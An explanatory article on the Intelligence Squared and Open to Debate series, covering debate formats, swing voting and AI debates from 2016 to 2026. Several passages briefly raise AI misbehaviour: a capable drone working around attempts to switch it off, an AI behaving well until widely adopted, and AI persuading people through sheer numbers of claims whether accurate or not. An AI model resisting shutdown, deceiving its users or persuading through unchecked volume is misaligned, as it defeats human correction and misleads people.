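# Intelligence Squared debates on AI risk and superintelligence

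## The two organisations and how they run a debate

Intelligence Squared is an events and media company in London that began staging public debates in 2002. Intelligence Squared US, an independent American non-profit, started in 2006 and changed its name to Open to Debate in April 2023. The two share an early history because the London company used to license its name to independent operators abroad, including one in Sydney. A recording from before 2023 with "Intelligence Squared" in its title may therefore come from either organisation. They have different owners and sources of money. Both have held many events on AI, including formal debates with a vote, talks and interviews.

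Three ideas recur in the events on AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. Someone can think superintelligence possible but loss of control unlikely, or worry about losing control of a system well short of superintelligence, so it matters which idea a speaker means.

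### The London company

Two media entrepreneurs, Jeremy O'Grady and John Gordon, set up the London company. O'Grady had co-founded The Week, a news digest, in 1995, and Gordon ran Xtreme Information, a firm that monitored the world's press. According to The Atlas Society's *The Bright Idea* (2010), a profile of the American series, the pair promised "intellectual heavyweights" and audience participation, and their monthly debates at the Royal Geographical Society sold out.

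The debates were combative. Dancona (2007), in *Join us in the great Intelligence2 debate*, contrasted them with round-table discussions and "vapid chat shows", and wrote that the speakers wanted to win both the argument and the audience's votes. He was announcing a partnership between the company and his magazine, The Spectator, so some of the praise is promotional, but there is no reason to doubt his description of the format. The votes were head counts. Nine days before the 2011 British referendum on changing the voting system to the alternative vote (AV), the company staged a debate on the motion "Vote for AV". The opening count was 168 for, 199 against and 112 "don't knows", according to openDemocracy's *Intelligence Squared AV debate*.

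The company has always run other events alongside formal debates. In September 2009 it sold £25 tickets to a panel of Oxford scientists on "The World in 2050" (Oxford Martin School, *IQ Squared Panel Discussion*, 2009). In 2012 the art consultant Amelie von Wedel, Yana Peel and the investor David Legg bought a majority stake. Over the following years the company broadened into interviews, lectures and conversations, many of them about a new book, and it now holds formal debates only occasionally. Intelligence Squared's *Meet the team* lists von Wedel and Legg as co-chairs and Matt McAllester as chief executive.

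Intelligence Squared's events on sale for early summer 2026 included an evening on life and death in the KGB, another on the legacy of George Michael and another with the novelist Colm Tóibín, with most tickets at around £20. An evening with an author has no motion, so the audience has nothing to vote on. Podnews' *Intelligence Squared* puts the total at 100 events a year and more than 35,000 people, or about 350 per event. The company also earns money by selling sponsorship of its events, podcasts and newsletter, and by producing private debates and discussions for firms. Intelligence Squared's *Partnerships* offers such clients a way to "position your brand as a thought leader".

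### The American non-profit

Robert Rosenkranz, who founded the American series, had made his fortune in insurance and investment. He gave part of it to centre-right causes and was a trustee of the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank. Riley (2011), in *Resolved*, traces the series to what Rosenkranz called the "dinner party problem". He thought that since the early Clinton years people had been unable to talk about public policy at dinner without the conversation turning angry. He suggested to the think tanks he supported that they debate the left in public. He told The New York Times in 2007 that they always said it was not their job to give the other side a forum, and that "there's nobody smart on the other side".

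As a birthday present, Rosenkranz's wife, the curator Alexandra Munroe, then hired a consultant to survey debate programmes in the United States and Europe. The survey led him to London. According to *50 Debates* (Kris, Wolfe and Donvan, 2011), the organisation's own anniversary book, he saw an Intelligence Squared debate in the autumn of 2005, bought the American rights on 18 January 2006, and held his first debate in New York on 27 September that year.

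He also paid for much of it. In 2011 he told Riley that he was still a central funder, though he would not say what a debate cost, and that after five years he wanted the series to support itself. Philanthropy Roundtable lists other donors, including the investor Paul Singer and the Bradley and Sackler foundations. In 2009, audience members paid $40 for a single ticket or up to $10,000 for a membership. The more expensive memberships included an invitation to supper after the debate.

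Rosenkranz, the founder, had known politics, chose many of the topics and helped word the motions, so it is fair to worry about bias. The guest list is somewhat reassuring, since early speakers included both the liberal economist Paul Krugman and Karl Rove, George W. Bush's political strategist. Rosenkranz's stated rule was to debate only questions with respectable arguments on both sides.

Most people who follow the debates have never attended one in person. In autumn 2006, during the first season, 40 public radio stations carried them. By January 2026 more than 330 stations carried the weekly one-hour programme, according to Open to Debate's *Bringing clarity to the chaos*. The debates are also available as podcasts and on YouTube. Since late 2025 Open to Debate has published a Substack newsletter, which passed 50,000 subscribers within about a month.

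The old name lasted until April 2023. In its press release on the change, Open to Debate (2023) cited political polarisation and the "echo chambers" in which people hear only their own side. It emphasised the word "Open" in the new name, meaning willing to listen and to disagree. Clea Conner, then chief executive, said that the renaming had been years in the making and also cited the loss of trust in American institutions. Rosenkranz asked for "more critical thinking and less emotion". The release does not mention the London company or the licence, so it is unclear whether anyone also wanted to end the confusion between the two bodies.

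The release claims that, on average, 32 per cent of the audience had changed their minds "from one side to the other" after a debate. The totals that the organisation announces at the end of an evening cannot confirm this figure because they show only the net movement.

### From the first vote to the second

An Oxford-style debate is named after the Oxford Union, the university's debating society. One side defends a motion, a single sentence such as "Global Warming Is Not a Crisis", and the other opposes it. The American series began with three speakers a side, each with eight minutes for an opening speech. By the 2010s it mostly used two a side.

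Judging by Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?*, the debates almost always follow the same order. The moderator reads out the motion, and the audience votes before the arguments begin. At the 2016 debate on AI, according to Open to Debate's transcript, every seat had a keypad on which 1 meant for the motion, 2 against and 3 undecided. John Donvan, the series' regular moderator since 2008, told the audience to be careful because the motion was worded negatively, so agreeing with it meant voting for "Don't". The organisers don't reveal the result of this first vote until the end.

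The debaters then give their opening statements, alternating between the sides. They usually prepare these in advance. There is no separate time for rebuttal, though later speakers can use part of their opening to answer earlier ones. In the cross-examination that follows, the debaters challenge each other directly and the moderator presses them on their opening statements. The audience then asks questions, and Donvan is strict about them. He wants each one to take less than 30 seconds and to help the debaters argue better with one another, and he does not want audience members to argue with the panel. Each debater then has two minutes to close, and everyone votes a second time, with the same three options.

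The side with the larger swing wins. A side's swing is its share of the second vote minus its share of the first, in percentage points. Suppose the first vote is 20 per cent for the motion, 60 per cent against and 20 per cent undecided, and the second is 34 per cent for, 62 per cent against and 4 per cent undecided. The side for the motion wins because it gained 14 points and the side against gained 2, even though 62 per cent of the audience voted against the motion in the second vote.

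On the first night in 2006, the motion was "We Must Tolerate a Nuclear Iran". Kris and colleagues report that support rose from 26 to 37 per cent and opposition from 47 to 53. Measured by swing, the supporters won by 11 points to 6, even though most of the audience opposed the motion.

The audience that night may not have known this was the rule. According to a January 2007 newspaper report, reprinted in the anniversary book, the audience chose the winner "by its final vote", which would mean the opponents of the motion won. Riley, writing in 2011, says the supporters won and describes the rule as the one used later. Either the organisers changed the rule after the first few debates or the reporter misunderstood it.

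Winning the final vote is easy to confuse with winning by swing. Riley also writes that the 2008 motion "Bush 43 Is the Worst President of the Last 50 Years" carried in spite of Karl Rove's efforts against it. It did carry, with 68 per cent of the final vote, but support had risen only from 65 per cent, while Rove's side rose from 17 to 27 per cent and so won by swing. By 2016 the audience could hardly have missed the swing rule, because Donvan explained it more than once before the first speaker stood up.

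### The tie

Under this rule, a debate is tied when both sides gain the same number of percentage points, whatever their final shares of the vote. In November 2008, a motion that Google violated its "Don't Be Evil" motto finished with 47 per cent for and 47 per cent against. Google's critics won because they had gained 26 points, up from 21 per cent, while its defenders had gained 16, up from 31 per cent.

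The real tie came in May 2015, on the motion "Smart Technology Is Making Us Dumb". Nicholas Carr, who had written a well-known book on how the internet affects the brain, argued for it with Andrew Keen, an internet entrepreneur turned critic of the industry. Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist at the chip maker Intel, and David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard, argued against it. Rosenkranz said in his introduction that "there's something to be said on both sides of this motion", according to the transcript from Open to Debate's *Smart Technology is Making Us Dumb* (2015).

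The audience seems to have agreed. KGOU, a public radio station in Oklahoma, reported the first vote as 37 per cent for the motion, 33 against and 30 undecided. The second was 47 for, 43 against and 10 undecided. Each side gained 10 points, so neither won, even though the motion had more supporters than opponents in both votes. When Keen returned the following year for the debate on AI, Donvan introduced him by recalling the tie, "the first and only time" it had happened in more than 100 debates.

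### Debates without a winner

The American organisation has other formats, some of which have no vote. In "Agree to Disagree", two or more people with opposing views discuss a question with the moderator, and nobody declares a winner. Open to Debate used it in 2021 for a series on Covid-19 that included an episode on vaccine passports. In "Unresolved", a format of the organisation's own, up to five people debate several resolutions in one session, and a speaker who supports one may oppose the next. This suits subjects on which people do not fall neatly into two sides. The organisation also broadcasts interviews on the state of public argument in America, and in late 2025 it held a round table on moderating.

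The full debates have also changed, and are now usually framed as questions. One side answers yes and the other no, as in a December 2025 debate on whether the US government should break up the big technology companies. The first programme under the new name, in April 2023, turned the 2011 motion "Men Are Finished" into the question "Are Men Finished and Should We Help Them?" Hanna Rosin, one of the original debaters, returned for it, having changed her mind since 2011.

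Audiences can vote on a question as easily as on a motion, but Open to Debate no longer seems to poll them routinely. When Donvan appeared in *Featuring 'Open to Debate'* on WNYC, New York public radio, the host, Brian Lehrer, who had moderated some of the earliest debates, described polling the audience as something the series did "at that time". Many of the newer debates have no audience in the room to poll. Only 17 of Open to Debate's 45 debates over the previous twelve months were live events, according to its announcement of a new chief executive, Lia Matthow, at the start of its twentieth year. It plans to hold more of its events and recordings in a dedicated space at Canyon, a new cultural venue in New York.

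## American debates on AI from 2016 to 2022

On 9 March 2016, Intelligence Squared US hosted a debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence" at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had just won the first game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The publicity for the debate mentioned critics who called AI an "existential threat" and asked whether the "Terminator" could become reality. But most of the debate was about jobs, who would own the technology, and whether a machine could have a mind.

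Rosenkranz introduced the debate by saying that he had spent four or five years using his own money to fund computer scientists who were trying to beat the stock market with machine learning, according to the transcript from Open to Debate. They beat the average by half to three-quarters of a percentage point, which was too little to build a business on. But six people had outperformed firms that would typically employ hundreds. Rosenkranz concluded that AI was difficult and that it could replace highly educated people.

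### Lanier and Keen for the motion

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research and a pioneer of virtual reality, spoke first. He wrote AI algorithms himself, and he and his friends had sold a machine vision company to Google. He said it would be crazy to deny that the research had promise, and objected only to the beliefs that people had built around it. He argued that engineers can measure whether a machine works but not whether it is intelligent or conscious, because nobody has defined those words precisely enough. He compared the belief in thinking machines to a religion, said he respected it, and asked only for "the separation of church and state".

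Lanier also argued that AI depends on the work of people who get neither credit nor pay. His lab worked on Skype's real-time translation. To keep up with current events, he said, such a system has to collect millions of new translations every day from people who don't know they are contributing. He used the phrase "premature mystery reduction" for the pretence that the software did this alone. He argued that this pretence would put translators out of work while the system still needed them, and he wanted to pay them instead. He disliked the idea of a basic income, partly because he thought an agency that handed out everyone's living would attract corruption.

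He made the same point about Go. AlphaGo drew on some 30 million moves from games between people, as Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* explained the next day. The example was soon outdated, since DeepMind's later program AlphaZero mastered Go by playing only against itself. Translation is a better example because translation systems still learn from what people have written. Paying the contributors would still be hard, because there are millions of them and each one's share might be tiny. A translator can also lose her job to cheap software whether or not anyone admits that it learned from people's writing.

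Andrew Keen talked more about power. He feared for the expert professions, which he called the backbone of the economy, and he did not expect Google, Facebook or Amazon to look after the people they displaced. He said Google's search algorithm had gathered up everyone's intelligence while the company kept the revenue. He concluded that people might one day be able to trust the promise of AI, but that politics and culture were moving much more slowly than the technology, and nobody had worked out how people would earn a living.

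### Rothblatt and Hughes against it

Martine Rothblatt had founded Sirius Satellite Radio, ran the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, and had commissioned a robot modelled on her wife. She saw AI's promise in replicating the human mind. She thought this would not require copying the brain's structure, just as an aeroplane flies without copying a bird. She hoped for a "mental wheelchair" that would take over for people with dementia, recognising their relatives and responding much as the patients themselves would have.

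She expected such minds to be friendly because people would choose the friendly ones. Nobody buys a stove that explodes, she argued, and hundreds of millions of users would likewise keep the friendly AI and "stamp out the unfriendly AI". She conceded that there would be some bad AI along the way. But buyers can only reject faults they notice, and they have little reason to reject a product that harms somebody else. An exploding stove obviously hurts its owner, whereas a surveillance system may suit the government that buys it. Buyers would also choose an AI system that behaves well until it is widely used.

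Rothblatt's argument also assumes that many people do the choosing. She expected millions of hackers to build AI from open-source software and Google to fade as IBM had. Keen replied that open source had had no success at all. That was wrong, since by 2016 the open-source system Linux ran a large share of the world's web servers. His narrower point, that a few companies owned the platforms most people used, was stronger.

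James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He defined AI so broadly that it included laws, universities and banking systems. He said these all store human intelligence outside any single head and that AI is the latest extension of it, so a vote for the motion was a vote against "the promise of human intelligence itself". He acknowledged bad uses, such as armies using AI to work out whom to kill and governments using it to suppress dissent. He said AI would make abundance possible but would not tax the rich or create a safety net, and repeated, "That is on us."

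I think this was the more careful of the two cases, but it changes the subject. If AI is just accumulated human reason, hardly anyone could oppose it, and the definition doesn't help us judge a particular system. Hughes's political conditions also somewhat helped the other side, because Keen could accept that AI would turn out well under good government and still say that nobody should trust the promise until the good government arrived.

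The two opponents of the motion disagreed about how technology would affect employment. Hughes had argued for a decade that machines would eventually do every job better than people, and he welcomed an end to "wage slavery". Rothblatt denied that new technology causes mass unemployment and pointed out that far more people had jobs than ever before. Keen told them to make up their minds. When he asked Rothblatt to name economists who shared her confidence, she answered that economists had repeatedly been wrong. Hughes and Rothblatt agreed on a remedy, a basic income for everyone, but Keen said in his closing statement that no government would have the money or the will to pay for it.

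### What the debaters said about loss of control

None of the four defended the argument that people might lose control of an advanced AI system. Nick Hill, an audience member, raised it before the moderator did. He said people had adapted to earlier technologies while they were the smartest beings on Earth, and asked what would happen once a machine was smarter and could replicate itself. Rothblatt called the contrast between humans and AI a false dichotomy, arguing that an intelligent machine would have to be as human as its makers. Lanier compared AI to markets, which also do things no planner can and which he said people should treat as tools. Neither explained how people would keep control.

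Later Donvan remarked that Keen's side had not used the takeover scenario, and quoted Elon Musk's warning that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Keen mentioned the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book he thought had influenced Musk, but declined to make the argument. He said it was absurd to think that robots would become conscious within five or ten years. He granted that it was "not impossible" but found the subject an unhealthy distraction from jobs and ownership. Keen was addressing a weak version of the worry. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a very capable system with badly chosen goals could be disastrous, and this argument does not depend on the system being conscious or arriving within the next decade.

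Hughes had already called takeover stories an "anthropomorphic projection" of an adolescent male fantasy. He suggested that an artificial mind might want to talk to whales or grow like moss on a mountain. He may be right that people imagine AI as too much like themselves, but he also said that nobody has any idea what artificial minds will be like. That ignorance is no reason to expect them to be harmless. He thought a catastrophe was a remote possibility, and recommended resilient information systems and the ability to switch off parts of the internet.

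Lanier came closest to describing a real loss of control. He thought engineers could already build a self-replicating armed drone, perhaps in a week-long workshop, and asked them not to. It made no difference to him whether such a machine was intelligent or merely broken, because either way somebody had designed it badly. The distinction makes no difference to the victims either, but it matters to anyone trying to stop the machine, because a capable drone, unlike a broken one, might work around attempts to switch it off.

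Another audience member drew applause by asking why anyone should trust people with AI when they had built their good life on slavery and the destruction of other species. Hughes said that one could have asked the same about the car, and that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, had too many good uses to give up. In his closing statement, Lanier urged people not to blame machines for what their makers do. Rothblatt asked the audience to think of AI as a work of art, and took comfort that people were discussing its ethics perhaps a century before it arrived.

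### The 2016 votes

Support for the motion in the hall rose from 30 to 59 per cent, while opposition fell from 41 to 30 per cent and the undecided share fell from 29 to 11 per cent. Lanier and Keen, who argued for the motion, therefore won with a gain of 29 points. Online viewers voted against the motion by 87 to 57, according to Vice.

The Vice reporter, who had written about future technology before, was among the audience members who switched sides. She arrived on the side of AI, but by the end she no longer believed that it would "save the world in any meaningful way". So at least one vote for the motion was against excessive hopes for AI and had little to do with existential risk.

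### Project Debater against Harish Natarajan

On 11 February 2019, the organisation helped to stage a debate between an AI system and a human at an IBM event in San Francisco. IBM's Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools, and Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championships, argued against. Donvan moderated. Both sides learned the topic 15 minutes beforehand, and each had two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two.

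Project Debater worked very differently from a modern chatbot. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, describe four main modules:

- The argument-mining module searched about 400 million newspaper articles, which IBM had already split into sentences and indexed. Neural networks ranked the sentences by how likely they were to contain a relevant argument, and further methods sorted them into those for and against the motion.
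- A knowledge base held general arguments that people had written or edited in advance. A ban on almost anything, for example, invites the objection that it will create a black market.
- The rebuttal module listed claims that the opponent might make, converted his speech into text, checked which of the claims he had actually made, and picked replies.
- The last module removed repetition, grouped similar arguments under themes such as poverty, and fitted them into a template for a speech.

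Across 78 test motions, about 42 per cent of the system's words came from newspaper articles, 27 per cent from the knowledge base and nearly 18 per cent from stock phrases. The rest was rebuttal. This fits Lanier's description of AI in 2016 rather well, as people had written most of the sentences. Carville and Kahn (2019), in *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*, credited the system with flashes of human humour and quoted its joking greeting to Natarajan, "I suspect you have never debated a machine." Slonim and colleagues explain that IBM scripted the greeting and told the audience so.

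Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies, citing research that preschool helps poor children, improves later schooling and reduces crime. It also called helping the less fortunate a moral obligation. Natarajan answered that the money could do more good elsewhere and that such subsidies often become a political gift to the middle class.

Before the debate, 79 per cent of the audience supported subsidies, as Project Debater did, and 13 per cent opposed them, as Natarajan did. Natarajan's share rose 17 points to 30 per cent (Synced, 2019), while Project Debater's fell 17 points to 62 per cent. Natarajan therefore won clearly, although VentureBeat (2019) treated the result as a draw because both changes were 17 points. About 700 people attended, and 416 voted both before and after the debate.

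Slonim and colleagues point out that the first vote put the machine at a disadvantage, since it had only 21 per cent of the audience left to win over and Natarajan had 87 per cent. This left the machine little room to gain. It is a less convincing explanation for the machine's loss of 17 points, although a side that starts with 79 per cent also has more supporters to lose.

Asked who had better enriched their knowledge, 58 per cent of the audience chose Project Debater and 20 per cent chose Natarajan, according to Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019). A Mercury News report, reprinted by Government Technology, says the audience chose Natarajan, but the same sentence calls the speaker "it" and says it argued for subsidies, so the reporter probably mixed up the names. The audience included many journalists and software engineers attending an IBM conference, who may have been more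 inclined than most people to admire the machine.

IBM's broader tests also put the system somewhat below expert debaters. Paid reviewers read its speeches on the 78 motions without knowing their source, and on 50 motions they gave it an average of at least 4 out of 5 for a "decent performance". Its opening speeches scored close to those of human experts and well above those of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Its failures often came from misidentifying the topic of the debate. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, for instance, it used arguments about livestock. Slonim and colleagues concluded that debate was an area "in which humans still prevail".

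### AI against champion debaters in 2026

By 2026 this was no longer true of written conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, with AI models such as Claude and GPT. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a debater or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research on average, and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

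The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 to 4.1 points on the measure used for this comparison. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate.

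In 2019, the audience learned more from Project Debater but moved towards Natarajan, whereas in the later experiments the AI seems to have persuaded people by supplying more information. But Project Debater and Natarajan had equal speaking time, so the tie between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters is probably the closer parallel. Natarajan could also use his voice and timing, and answer his opponent in front of the audience. In the experiments, each persuader wrote to one person, and nobody argued the other side.

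Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A debate audience votes within minutes of the closing statements, when any such effect would be near its peak.

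### Acemoglu and West on harm and good

The organisation returned to the dangers of AI on 2 September 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, with the question "Will artificial intelligence do more harm than good?" Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argued that it would, against Darrell West, who directed governance studies at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The episode used the "Agree to Disagree" format, so the audience did not vote.

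Acemoglu limited his answer to AI "on its current path". He told listeners to forget about superintelligence and said that human-level AI might come in perhaps 200 years (Open to Debate transcript, 2022). Judging by what AI systems could do four years later, that estimate was far too long, but his argument did not depend on it. He argued that AI in practice meant online advertising, surveillance and automation, and that all three gave more power to companies and governments that already had plenty. Citing his own research, he said that automation had been a major cause of inequality and stagnant wages in the United States over four decades, even before AI.

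West agreed that AI was increasing inequality and that companies had misused personal data. He blamed policy, saying that America had for decades left the big decisions about technology to private firms and that it taxed them too lightly. Cars had once been very dangerous, he said, but governments and manufacturers introduced seat belts and airbags. He saw the same correction beginning with AI. His example was California's privacy law, which would affect products elsewhere because companies could hardly build one product for California and another for Nevada.

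The disagreement was mainly about how reliably societies make such corrections. Acemoglu replied that they are slow and sometimes fail. Medieval lords and religious authorities monopolised the improved mills and charged peasants exorbitant prices to use them. In the British Industrial Revolution, textile workers got lower wages and longer hours, and by his account conditions took more than a hundred years to start improving. He added that counting on a correction makes it less likely, because people who take it for granted don't fight for it. West said he did not think correction was automatic, only that people could choose better policies and had begun to do so.

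West's strongest example was mobile phones, which had let farmers and fishermen in poor countries find buyers beyond their local market. Acemoglu agreed and cited a study of fishermen in Kerala, India, but pointed out that the phones had given the fishermen better information without replacing them. He wanted more technology of that kind, and thought that the companies developing AI were mostly building technology that replaces workers.

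## Debates and talks since ChatGPT in the United States and London

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Intelligence Squared US debated it on 24 February 2023, shortly before becoming Open to Debate, and has held several more debates on AI since then. Most have been about a single use or effect of the technology. These are the main ones, with the closing vote for the debate on work:

| Date | Question | For the first answer | For the second answer |
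|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Will ChatGPT do more harm than good? | Yes: Gary Marcus | No: Keith Teare |
| 8 December 2023 | Will AI kill the future of the creative arts? | Yes: Jonathan Taplin | No: Rebecca Fiebrink |
| Summer 2025 | Could dating an AI be better than dating a human? | Yes: Thao Ha | No: Justin Garcia |
| October 2025 | Wartime kill switch: human or AI? | Human: Elliot Ackerman, Laura Walker McDonald | AI: Michael Horowitz, Jack Shanahan |
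| 25 February 2026 | Will AI make work obsolete? | Yes: Andrew Yang, Simon Johnson (21%) | No: Chris Hughes, Rumman Chowdhury (62%) |
| 16 April 2026 | Will the AI bubble burst? | Yes: Ryan Cummings | No: Magnus Grimeland |

Two other debates covered the chips AI needs, one about America's race with China and one about whether Europe was too late to compete.

Between January 2025 and early June 2026, Open to Debate released no episodes with titles about existential risk, superintelligence, pausing AI development, open models or AI regulation in general. These subjects were receiving public attention elsewhere. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The Munk Debates in Toronto had already held a debate in June 2023 on the motion that AI research and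 development "poses an existential threat" (the full wording is in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023)).

### ChatGPT and the creative arts

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued against ChatGPT, and Keith Teare, an entrepreneur who runs the investment company SignalRank, defended it. Open to Debate had advertised the event in a newsletter written in ChatGPT's voice. According to the *Newsletter*, Marcus would argue that the chatbot could produce racist and sexist language and help people spread disinformation. When introducing the question, Open to Debate (2023) also mentioned the fear that people who relied on ChatGPT would get worse at reasoning and writing. ChatGPT's supporters pointed to its versatility and the range of data behind it.

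Marcus had long thought that systems of this kind were less capable than they looked. A system whose answers are often wrong but sound confident can still do a lot of damage once millions of people use it. A month after the debate, although he did not expect superintelligence soon, he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

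In the December debate, Jonathan Taplin argued that AI would kill the future of the creative arts, and Rebecca Fiebrink disagreed. Donvan introduced Taplin as a former tour manager for Bob Dylan who had produced Martin Scorsese's *Mean Streets*. Fiebrink is an artist and a professor of creative computing in London. Open to Debate's *Will AI Kill the Future of the Creative Arts?* gives two arguments for yes. The first is that AI has no experience of human emotion, so its art will lack depth. The second is that it can make art quickly and cheaply, which could leave human artists undervalued and poorer.

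These arguments don't fit together very well. If AI art is shallow and audiences care about depth, they should keep paying human artists. The economic argument requires only buyers who will settle for passable work, and advertising and stock illustration have plenty of them. The other side argued that AI is another tool, opens art to people without training, and will create new kinds of work. All of that could be true even if many working illustrators lose their income.

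Two of the later speakers had a commercial interest in the side they took. Garcia, who argued that an AI could not be better to date than a person, is chief scientific adviser to the dating company Match.com. Grimeland, who argued that the AI bubble would not burst, founded the venture capital firm Antler. Open to Debate discloses both roles in its episode notes.

### Chip controls and the race with China

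The debate most closely related to regulation was "Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?", which Open to Debate released on 16 May 2025. It was the second in the Hopkins Forum, a series run with the SNF Agora Institute at Johns Hopkins University. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022.

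Supporters expect the shortage to hold back Chinese AI. The objection in Open to Debate's programme notes is that the controls might "inadvertently accelerate China's drive for self-sufficiency". A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has to buy from a Chinese manufacturer, which can spend the money on improving its own chips.

The controls might do both, slowing China for several years and leaving it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Whether that would benefit the United States overall depends largely on when the most important advances in AI come. People who expect them within five years will care mostly about the early delay, while those who expect them in thirty will worry more about the stronger Chinese industry. In late 2026, the best openly released Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones, but nobody knows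 how large the gap would have been without the controls.

Chip controls also differ from a pause because they are meant to slow one country so that another can stay ahead, and the leading country may speed up. A lead reduces the risk of losing control of AI only if the leader uses some of the extra time to make its systems safer.

### Humans and AI in war

The debate on autonomous weapons dealt most directly with loss of control. It was probably recorded at a live event on AI in warfare that Open to Debate held in New York with the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The publicity firm Shore Fire Media gives the date of the event as 15 September 2025. The original title was a question about a "kill switch", meaning a way for people to override a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Open to Debate changed this to "kill decisions" when it repeated the episode in April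 2026.

Ackerman, a novelist who had served in the Marines and the CIA, and McDonald, an adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued for human decisions. Their side argued that killing in war requires moral reasoning, empathy and someone who can be held legally accountable. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can stand trial, but if a weapon picks the wrong target on its own, the commander can blame the software and the manufacturer can blame the way the army used it.

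Both speakers on the other side had worked on military AI at the Pentagon. Shanahan was the first director of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Horowitz had helped revise its policy on autonomous weapons. The usual case for giving machines a larger part in the decision is that they react faster than people and don't get tired, frightened or vengeful. Speed is the strongest of these arguments. Ships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would take too long to approve each shot.

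The question oversimplified the choice. The Pentagon policy that Horowitz worked on requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not that a person approve every shot. A commander might choose each target or authorise a weapon to attack any tank it finds in a given area over the next hour. Either side could describe the second arrangement as human control or machine control, depending on its argument.

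The debate aired again because of the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026. Open to Debate called it "prescient" and said that both sides in the war had made heavy use of drones and AI-driven targeting. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

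A thousand targets a day is one every minute and a half. Many people can check targets at the same time, so the figure does not prove that anyone was careless. But if each person has only a few minutes per target and the system is usually right, they may approve its suggestions out of habit. Requiring a human to decide would not prevent this unless that person also had enough time and information to refuse.

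### Whether AI will make work obsolete

The debate on work took place before a live audience at Johns Hopkins's Bloomberg Center in Washington on 25 February 2026. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, and Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, argued that AI would make work obsolete. Their opponents were Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

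Open to Debate's *The Hopkins Forum* (2026) introduced the question with a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 25 per cent of the global labour market "could be lost to AI". This overstates the estimate. In 2023 the bank's economists wrote that AI could do up to a quarter of current work tasks. If AI takes over a quarter of each accountant's tasks, a firm might dismiss one accountant in four, or keep them all and take on more clients.

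The yes side argued that AI could become efficient enough to threaten nearly every job. The no side argued that it would mostly help people do their work, and that people had kept working through the industrial revolution and the arrival of computers. That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because earlier machines replaced particular skills and workers moved to jobs the machines could not do. Yang's side had to show that AI could learn the new jobs too, which would leave workers with fewer jobs to move to.

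The two sides had more in common than one might expect from the question. Yang had run for president in 2020 promising every American adult $1,000 a month, and Hughes had also campaigned for a guaranteed income. A listener could agree with much of what Johnson had published and still vote against him, because *Power and Progress* (2023), which he wrote with Daron Acemoglu, argues that societies can choose technology that helps workers instead of replacing them.

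Politico reported that the audience voted no by 62 per cent to 21 at the end of the debate, but it gave no opening vote, so the swing can't be calculated. The result is weak evidence of how worried the audience was, because "obsolete" is a very strong word, and somebody who expected AI to eliminate a third of all jobs could reasonably have voted no. One reader of the announcement thought the discussion was too narrow, commenting that debates about AI and jobs concentrate on people with degrees and that it would be better to ask what happens to those who don't have that option.

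### The London panel on existential risk

Intelligence Squared addressed existential risk most directly on 28 September 2023, five weeks before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. With the Southbank Centre, a London arts complex, it presented "Is AI an Existential Threat to Humanity?" in the Queen Elizabeth Hall. Tickets started at £15, and there was a free live stream (Southbank Centre, 2023). Madhumita Murgia, the AI editor of the Financial Times, chaired the discussion.

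The Southbank Centre called the evening a debate but did not assign sides or announce a motion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the best-known AI researcher on the panel. The panel also included Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal; Carl Miller, who studied social media at the think tank Demos; and Sougwen Chung, an artist who works with machines.

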